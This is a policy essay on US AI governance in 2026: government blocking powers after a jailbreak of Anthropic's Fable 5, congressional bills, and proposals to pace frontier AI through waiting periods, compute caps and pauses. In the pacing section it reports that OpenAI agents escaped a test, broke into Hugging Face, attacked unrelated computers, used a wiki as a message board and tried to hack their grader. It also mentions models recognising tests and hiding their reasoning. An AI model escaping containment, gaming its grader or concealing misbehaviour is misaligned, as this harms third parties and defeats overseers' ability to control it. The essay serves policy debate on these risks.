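Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the department told Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone.

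The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

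Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws found as minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake in the result.

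The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Commerce had used a kind of letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice or comment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied to foreigners from every country. It also casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives the weights or source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, partly on that ground.

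### The bills in Congress

By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a blocking power of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under the draft, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

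The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would leave out hacking, the main reason a blocking power had seemed urgent. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week, but four days later there was still no public text.

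On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks would apply the rest of the time, with civil penalties for violations. States could adopt stronger protections.

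| Proposal | When officials could act | Who would start the process | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's framework | On one of four listed grounds | An agency, possibly through a court | Fine the company, stop new releases, restrict existing models |
| Senate draft | When they judge a model unsafe | Not settled in September 2026 | Block a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Stop a model |
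| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Issue an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Risk of catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Department | Order a developer to slow or shut down a model |

The Senate draft would let officials stop an unsafe model before anyone outside the company had used it. An emergency power, as in the SAFE AI Act, delays fewer products and needs fewer staff, but officials may not recognise the emergency in time. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management website, objects that such proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, when it is unclear what evidence would count. The threshold can also be very high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to catastrophic risk,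 for which the bill sets the same minimum casualties or damage as the state laws. A model that repeatedly broke into small companies' computers might never meet that threshold.

The political record gives some reason to doubt that a strong version will pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. But within three months of Anthropic's proposal, senior senators from both parties were discussing a power that Axios had described as well outside the debate.

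### How far the aviation and drug comparisons hold

Before the FAA certifies a large airliner, the manufacturer must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. It must also show that a catastrophic failure of any system is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. They can estimate such small probabilities because they have decades of records on how often parts fail, and because investigators study every serious crash.

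AI regulators have no agreed tests of this kind and no long record of failures. Most of the catastrophes they worry about have never happened, so regulators cannot estimate how often they will. Aircraft parts mostly fail through wear or bad design, whereas a model's safeguards can also fail because people are deliberately trying to defeat them. A model can also become more capable after approval if someone gives it better tools or lets it run for longer.

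*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by assessors they chose. After the June order, Anthropic admitted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires, and how easily someone could find it. The Fable 5 jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right.

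Drug regulators show that an agency can judge a product without fully understanding how it works. Doctors use some medicines whose mechanism nobody has explained, because trials showed that patients who took them did better. But in a drug trial, researchers give the product to people like those who will later use it and record what happens. They can't test whether a model helps terrorists this way, because they would have to give it to would-be terrorists. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and a model would be obsolete long before then. He wants drug regulators to become faster and less sceptical, because he expects AI to produce many more good drugs than they can handle.

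The comparison still holds in part. It is reasonable to require a company that wants to sell a risky product to pay for evidence about it and let someone else check that evidence. Officials can also withdraw a product before they fully understand what went wrong, as aviation authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. The same case shows the risk of relying on certification, because the FAA had approved the aircraft after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the work.

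Nobody can yet certify a model as safe in the way the FAA certifies an airliner. But a regulator could tell that a company had skipped a test, denied an evaluator access, or built a model with a dangerous ability that its safeguards did not contain. The aviation comparison therefore supports Anthropic's first three grounds for blocking a model better than it supports a general certificate of safety.

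The rules for nuclear sites and biological laboratories may be a better guide. Officials sort these facilities by how much harm they could do and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American agencies publish similar hazard levels for AI within six months. Hazard levels suit the available evidence, because testers can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can predict how often people will misuse it. People would still disagree about where to draw the lines between levels.

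### Would officials use the power fairly?

Critics of a blocking power can now point to a real case, the June order. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects that the government published no criteria and acted against only one company. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the same jailbreak could elicit similar abilities from GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. R Street warns that any later administration could now use export law against a company it found inconvenient.

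There is some evidence that the government was not only pursuing a grudge. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But a company that receives such a request has no published reasons to dispute and no obvious decision to appeal.

Rozenshtein and Anthropic both conclude that Congress should write standards and define a process. That would help because a judge could check an order against the criteria in the statute. But American courts often defer to the government on national security, so a right of appeal may protect companies less than they hope. Even under a new law, an administration that disliked the procedure could send another letter, unless Congress or the courts prevented officials from using export controls in this way.

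### What would blocking cost?

Frontier models have many uses, so blocking one stops good uses as well as bad. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. When it went offline, they could no longer use it for programming, research or anything else, and security staff lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Partial restrictions block fewer good uses. On 26 June, before the controls ended, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A law could require officials to choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger.

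Approval could also protect the companies that already lead the market. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt start-ups, so the burden would fall on a challenger that had just crossed one of them. To improve relations after June, Anthropic promised dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing, which a smaller rival might struggle to match. Funding the tests through a government charge that rose with revenue would reduce the leading companies' advantage.

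### Models that no order can recall

A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so officials would have to decide before publication and could not reverse a mistaken approval. That is a reason to examine open-weight models more strictly, although stricter review would also burden the researchers and small firms that rely on them.

American officials have even less control over models built abroad. If Kimi K2.7 could do what the government feared from Fable 5, removing Fable 5 did little to stop a determined attacker. Blocking works best against a model that can do something no available model can, and it works only until someone else releases an equivalent.

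That delay can still be valuable. If competitors need six months to catch up, banks and software companies have up to six months to repair their systems. The benefit is smaller for biological weapons, since stockpiles and detection systems take years to build.

### Who decides when experts disagree?

In his November essay, Amodei argued that the government should also be able to block internal training and use, and asked for a well-defined process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that contested judgements seem impossible to avoid because the science of risk assessment is not good enough. He sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but still supports it because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and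 benefits of their own activities in the public's interest.

If officials cannot block a release, the company decides, and it earns money from the model only if it releases it. Disputed science is therefore a poor reason to leave the decision with the company. It is a better reason to restrict how officials decide, since they may have interests of their own. People who expect officials to be merely clumsy can accept Lifland's argument, but those who expect them to reward allies and punish critics might reasonably prefer the company's judgement, at least for models whose dangers are modest.

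### How the date changes the case

If the timeline is short and abilities are growing quickly, a wrongly released model may do more damage, and society will have less time to learn from it before a more powerful one arrives. But the regulator will also be inexperienced when it has to make its most important decisions.

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. A new agency catches 30 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the safe ones, so on average it blocks about six safe models for every dangerous one it stops. After ten years of practice, it might catch 80 per cent and wrongly block 2 per cent, which is about one safe model for every two dangerous ones. In this invented example, someone with a short timeline who supports blocking must think that stopping one dangerous release is worth delaying about six harmless models. That is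 much easier to believe if the danger is an epidemic than if it is a wave of ordinary computer crime.

Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s can ask for better tests first and wider powers for the agency as it improves. Anthropic allows for this by suggesting that legislators could start with a lighter approach and reconsider it as models advance. But someone with a long timeline may still want an emergency power soon, because a model that is very good at hacking can do serious damage without transforming society.

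An emergency power could also take effect soonest, as it would under the SAFE AI Act. At first, officials would probably have to rely on evidence from the companies and a few outside evaluators, so they would be most useful against dangers that were already fairly obvious.

A power to block only public releases has a more basic fault for anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because a company could keep such a model to itself and officials would have no release to block. In his June framework, Amodei asked companies to report on the risks of their internal models but aimed the power to block mainly at deployment. His November version would also let the government stop internal training and use. People with long timelines have less reason to let officials interfere in a company's private research, because they think it will be many years before that research produces anything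 so dangerous.

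## Should the law slow AI development itself?

A government that can block models still has to judge each one as fast as companies produce them. Pacing would slow production. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability first appears, in one country or worldwide. Companies would keep training and selling models, whereas a full pause would stop them from improving their models. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

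Mowshowitz thinks most supporters of pacing want AI to improve at least as fast as their opponents want it to. But they expect automated research to make progress many times faster than that unless someone prevents it. A person who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development will see little for pacing to prevent.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but left open when anyone should use them. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and that Washington called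 it a hoax. On 8 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would make pacing compulsory.

### Amodei's reasons and his plan

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. He fears this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. METR's November estimate supports his claim that progress has sped up, but how much of the speedup AI caused is still disputed.

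His other reason is that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

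*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other places where OpenAI's agents turned up that summer, including a German software wiki that they used as a message board and a non-public Medicare statistics website. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

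These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their agents. They are weaker evidence for slowing down, because a company might fix the problem with better test environments and closer monitoring, without slowing research. Amodei answers that such precautions take time, and that the agents are improving faster than the precautions.

His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether the companies keep their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law usually stops rivals from agreeing to produce less. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above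 all China.

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block them.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
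- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Models that reached certain levels of ability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

A company that leads AI development has an interest in slowing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His is a good argument against companies setting the pace among themselves, but a weaker one against a law, which could bind Anthropic too.

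### Five ways to slow down

#### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars a company from using a new frontier model to improve later models for a fixed time after training it. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency lengthen the period substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that the period could grow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

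In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. They hoped it would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. A stricter version, called a "freeze", bars models above a certain ability from AI research altogether.

A simple calculation shows how much time a waiting period gains. While the company waits, its researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

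delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

Here *W* is the length of the wait, and *g* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old. If the new model makes research 1.1 times faster, a 90-day wait delays research by about 8 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 45 days, and if ten times as fast, 81 days. Each major new model adds another delay. A waiting period therefore slows research little while AI contributes little to it, but becomes a serious restriction as AI takes over the research.

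#### Caps on research computing

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15 per cent but illustrates the idea with a cap of 20 per cent. In its example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Under the 20 per cent cap, the share for customers would rise to 51 per cent, and the share for safety research would also rise. The company would keep all its chips and could earn money from them, so a cap would cost it less than switching them off.

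Lifland and colleagues had earlier proposed minimum shares for other uses, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They would require a company to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. This is meant to discourage it from passing off capability research as safety work, because few companies would want to publish a discovery that made their next model better.

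In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) slightly prefer a cap to a waiting period but would combine the two if that were politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when AI is doing the research.

#### Delayed training runs

A company can also postpone a single large training run. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the aims its developers intend. A law could require a similar gap between runs, though Amodei's five principles do not include such a requirement.

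#### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Waiting periods and compute caps apply no matter how safe a model is. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a company whose model reached a stated level of ability would instead have to improve safety and security to match before training the model further or starting to use it. The company might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

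This approach delays only the models that need delaying, and it rewards a company for solving safety problems quickly. Lifland and colleagues' ideal law is similar and would set a maximum risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, enforced by outside assessors. Even that limit is loose, since it would allow roughly an 11 per cent chance over a year. Lifland and colleagues do not think anyone can run such a system well yet, because nobody can measure these risks reliably. For now they prefer limits on computing power, which auditors can measure.

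#### A full pause

A pause would stop all work on making frontier models more capable, including models that only a company's staff use. Lifland and colleagues suggest a simple way to enforce one by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They see this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

One company could also pause alone. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* for a conditional version, in which a leading company would stop its capability research, move the researchers to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody did, it would resume training. The company would lose some of its lead but would find out whether its competitors meant what they said about slowing down.

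### How much time would these measures gain?

In December 2026, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates for the measures in Amodei's essay. The project had already made a rough estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
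| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement | About a year |

The estimates for waiting periods depend on generous assumptions. The longer wait starts in January 2027, which no legislature could manage. It also covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues for as long as AI research is speeding itself up, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

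The waiting-period figures are medians from wide ranges of simulated futures, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer. They also rest on the project's view that AI will soon do most AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and a two-month delay would move it to about July. If models help research less than the project thinks, the milestones will come later anyway and a waiting period will delay them less.

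The six-week delay gains little because the company's researchers keep working. They can test ideas on smaller models, improve existing models with reinforcement learning, and design a better training run. They can also use the chips reserved for the postponed run for other research. The company therefore loses six weeks on one activity but keeps most of its progress in the rest. The postponement also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

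Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring what Anthropic gave up, while Lifland is measuring how much later dangerous AI arrives, so both can be right. Even by Lifland's smaller number, the delay is useful if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, since that work helps whether or not the next model arrives later.

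### Could anyone enforce a speed limit?

A company under a waiting period could comply on most of its chips and break the rule on the rest. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule, even one that never mentions computing power, therefore needs an audited account of how a company uses its chips.

Larsen and Dean describe how such an account would work. For each job run on its chips, the company records who ordered it, the type of chip, the hours used and the model or data involved. AI tools and staff then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor checks the records.

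Sorting the jobs is difficult because some methods, such as those that make a model follow instructions more faithfully, improve both safety and the product. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. In the longer version on the proposal's website, they argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's computing, a company that reported 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows.

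SB 27 shows how hard these ideas are to write into law. From 1 April 2027, the bill would impose a compute cap and a waiting period on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The text does not yet give the percentage for the cap or the number of days for the waiting period. From July 2027, a state office could add other limits on the rate of progress.

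Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but found serious loopholes. Both rules cover only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with a smaller one. Methods are improving so fast that a new small model may already beat the larger one the company would otherwise have to use during the wait. A company could also let start-ups do research with its latest model and then obtain the results. Independent checks on how companies use their computing would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might gain a year, but call that quite optimistic.

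### What would you do with the time?

Amodei says he rejected the pause that others proposed in 2023 because of this question. Models at the time could not carry out long tasks or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers can learn from them how to build safer ones.

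Anthropic's choices give some idea of how a company might use the time. According to Parekh, it has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Governments could use the time too, for example to improve security around biology laboratories, which the economics writer Noah Smith mentions in his introduction to essays on pacing by the Institute for Progress. Amodei adds that the public needs time to decide how it wants to use AI.

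In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues more generally that learning to build each new level of AI safely takes time, and that a developer that moves on too soon will fail. He adds that AI models can do much of the safety research, and faster than people can, but they need some time too. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.

One economic model suggests that slowing AI development may do little to reduce risk beyond what more safety research can achieve. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory shifts computing from customers to safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. The laboratory still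 reaches each level of capability on the same date. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

In that model, nearly all the benefit comes from doing more safety research, and very little from the delay. The result depends on Gan's assumptions about how much service customers can lose and how well safety research works, and nobody has good data on how well the research works. Larsen and Dean propose the opposite, giving customers more computing power. A legislator who doubts that pacing is feasible could still require companies to spend more on safety.

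More time may also produce false confidence. In *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, Iyer (2026) expects a slowdown to seem successful and then go badly wrong five to ten years later, because models increasingly recognise tests and can do more reasoning without writing it down. If researchers spend a year removing the misbehaviour they can see, they may end up with models that hide it better.

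### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the work. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

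In July 2026, the AI Futures Project described its preferred outcome in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it says is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the message as "slow everything down". The ten-year delay is five to ten times as long as the one Amodei hopes for.

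The two sides disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If it is mainly a matter of careful engineering, thousands of people and millions of AI agents could achieve a great deal in a year. But a year may produce only a better list of unsolved problems if alignment needs scientific ideas that nobody has yet had. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence. The disagreement matters in practice because American companies may be able to slow down for some months on their own, but they cannot slow down for ten years unless China does too.

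### Would China overtake the United States?

Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead, and a delay of a year or two would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept their present pace. His plan therefore depends on slowing China as well. In remarks that Iyer quotes, he expects to gain the extra year or two mostly from "each side slowing itself down" while the United States blocks theft and shipments of materials to China.

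#### Slower copying

Some of China's progress comes from copying American work. Chinese companies can train their models on answers from American models, and might steal weights or research secrets. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing AI development in the United States would therefore slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models and worse methods to copy. If a Chinese company stays eight months behind the leading American company by copying it, then slowing the American company slows the Chinese one by the same amount.

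This argument applies only to the part of Chinese progress that depends on copying. As American companies slow down, a Chinese company that does its own research will catch up with them and can then keep going without anything to copy. The argument weakens as the share of Chinese progress from independent research grows, and nobody has published a good estimate of that share. Parrack argues that if China can steal a new model as soon as it exists, the nominal American lead is worth little, and American companies might do better to spend a few months on security than on extending it.

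#### The lead in computing power

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has room to slow AI development because its main advantage is computing power. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times faster if their models were equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because researchers cannot keep dividing a project into more simultaneous experiments.

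On these numbers, if both laboratories spend 64 per cent of their computing on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the American one could cut its share to 20 per cent and still have slightly more research computing than its rival. At 15 per cent it would have about 18 per cent less than its rival and would progress a little more slowly. So a cap of around 20 per cent on that share would remove the whole advantage in research speed but leave the existing lead of some months roughly unchanged. The calculation ignores copying and assumes that the Chinese laboratory stays the same size.

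Parrack considers what might upset this. China could pool its computing power in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. Export controls could fail, or the United States could lose its lead by accident. He thinks the United States could still run more AI systems than China. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China for everything else, including defence.

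He also suggests that pacing might slow development less than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a company that avoided such setbacks by pacing itself might go just as fast overall. This may be true of a modest slowdown, but hardly of one that lasts several years.

#### Export controls

The American lead in computing power depends partly on US rules that stop China from buying the best chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills to tighten the controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names them as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.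 Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Chinese leaders could reasonably distrust a country that asks them to slow down while cutting off their supply of chips. But the United States could offer to ease the controls in a negotiation. The two governments have started smaller, with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

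#### Checking an agreement

An international agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Carlsmith thinks computing power offers some leverage, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specialised supply chain. New ideas are much harder to monitor, and as methods improve, any chips that inspectors have missed become more useful. If methods doubled in efficiency every year, 1,000 hidden chips could do after three years what would have taken 8,000 at the start. An agreement that caught most cheating in its first year might not be strict enough by its fourth.

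An agreement that allowed some progress would be more complicated than a complete halt. Inspectors from several countries would have to decide when a new model was safe enough, and Carlsmith thinks they would struggle to do so without learning one another's secrets. He also worries that an international body strong enough to control AI development could concentrate a dangerous amount of power.

Kowalski (2026) reports in *Amodei Backs an AI Pause Only if China Joins* that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China but thinks one is very unlikely. Amodei does not think Anthropic or the United States should stop alone. Lifland accepts that negotiations might fail, but would stop first and then try to negotiate.

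#### How much does the lead matter?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but questions whether a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. It is not obvious how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, since factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why Americans should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

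This objection is strongest if AI takes decades to change armies and economies, because a six-month lead would then matter no more than it does in most technologies. If AI is about to take over its own development, a few months could be decisive, so people with short timelines have more reason to fear China's progress. They also have more reason to fear America's, because losing control of AI, the danger that slowing down is meant to address, would be more urgent too.

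### What if transformative AI is decades away?

How much harm an unnecessary slowdown does depends on the policy used and on why transformative AI is taking so long. If AI is poor at improving AI, waiting periods will do almost no harm, because researchers lose little by using a model that is a few months old. If models improve quickly but organisations take decades to adopt them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, slower research will matter less than it seems, because many hospitals and offices will still be learning to use older models.

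A compute cap could do much more harm if transformative AI needs twenty more years of research, because it would slow that research directly. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. Cutting the share of a laboratory's computing power used for research from 64 to 15 per cent would therefore halve its research speed, and twenty years of research would take about forty. Nobody proposes to keep a cap in place for that long, and customers would get more computing power in the meantime. But a law is easier to keep than to repeal, so a cap written for an emergency in 2027 might still be in force long after it was clear that there had been none.

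Slowing AI development would most hurt the people whom better AI could have helped. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose safe transformative AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. A one-year delay would lose 2 per cent of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2 percentage points. Someone who cares mostly about people who are ill today would demand a larger reduction, and someone who counts many future generations would accept a smaller one.

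If the danger is twenty years away, a slowdown now is unlikely to lower the risk by even that much. Researchers would spend the extra year on models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones, as Amodei's own remark about bacteria implies. They would learn more from the same delay later.

A slowdown could also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a rush of investment, which a pause would probably end by alarming investors. AI might then advance only as fast as computer chips improve. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks this fear is badly exaggerated. She doubts that people would forget for long about a technology as useful as AI, and thinks that stopping it too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. Carlsmith warns of the opposite problem,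 an "overhang", in which unused progress builds up during a slowdown and then reaches an unprepared society all at once.

Pacing rules that take effect only when needed avoid most of these drawbacks. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". A government could require companies to keep audited records of their computing power now, and write into law a waiting period that starts only when AI is doing a stated share of AI research. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s could accept those rules because they would require only some bookkeeping until then, but a person who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would want the government to start slowing development at once.

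## What power should states and courts keep?

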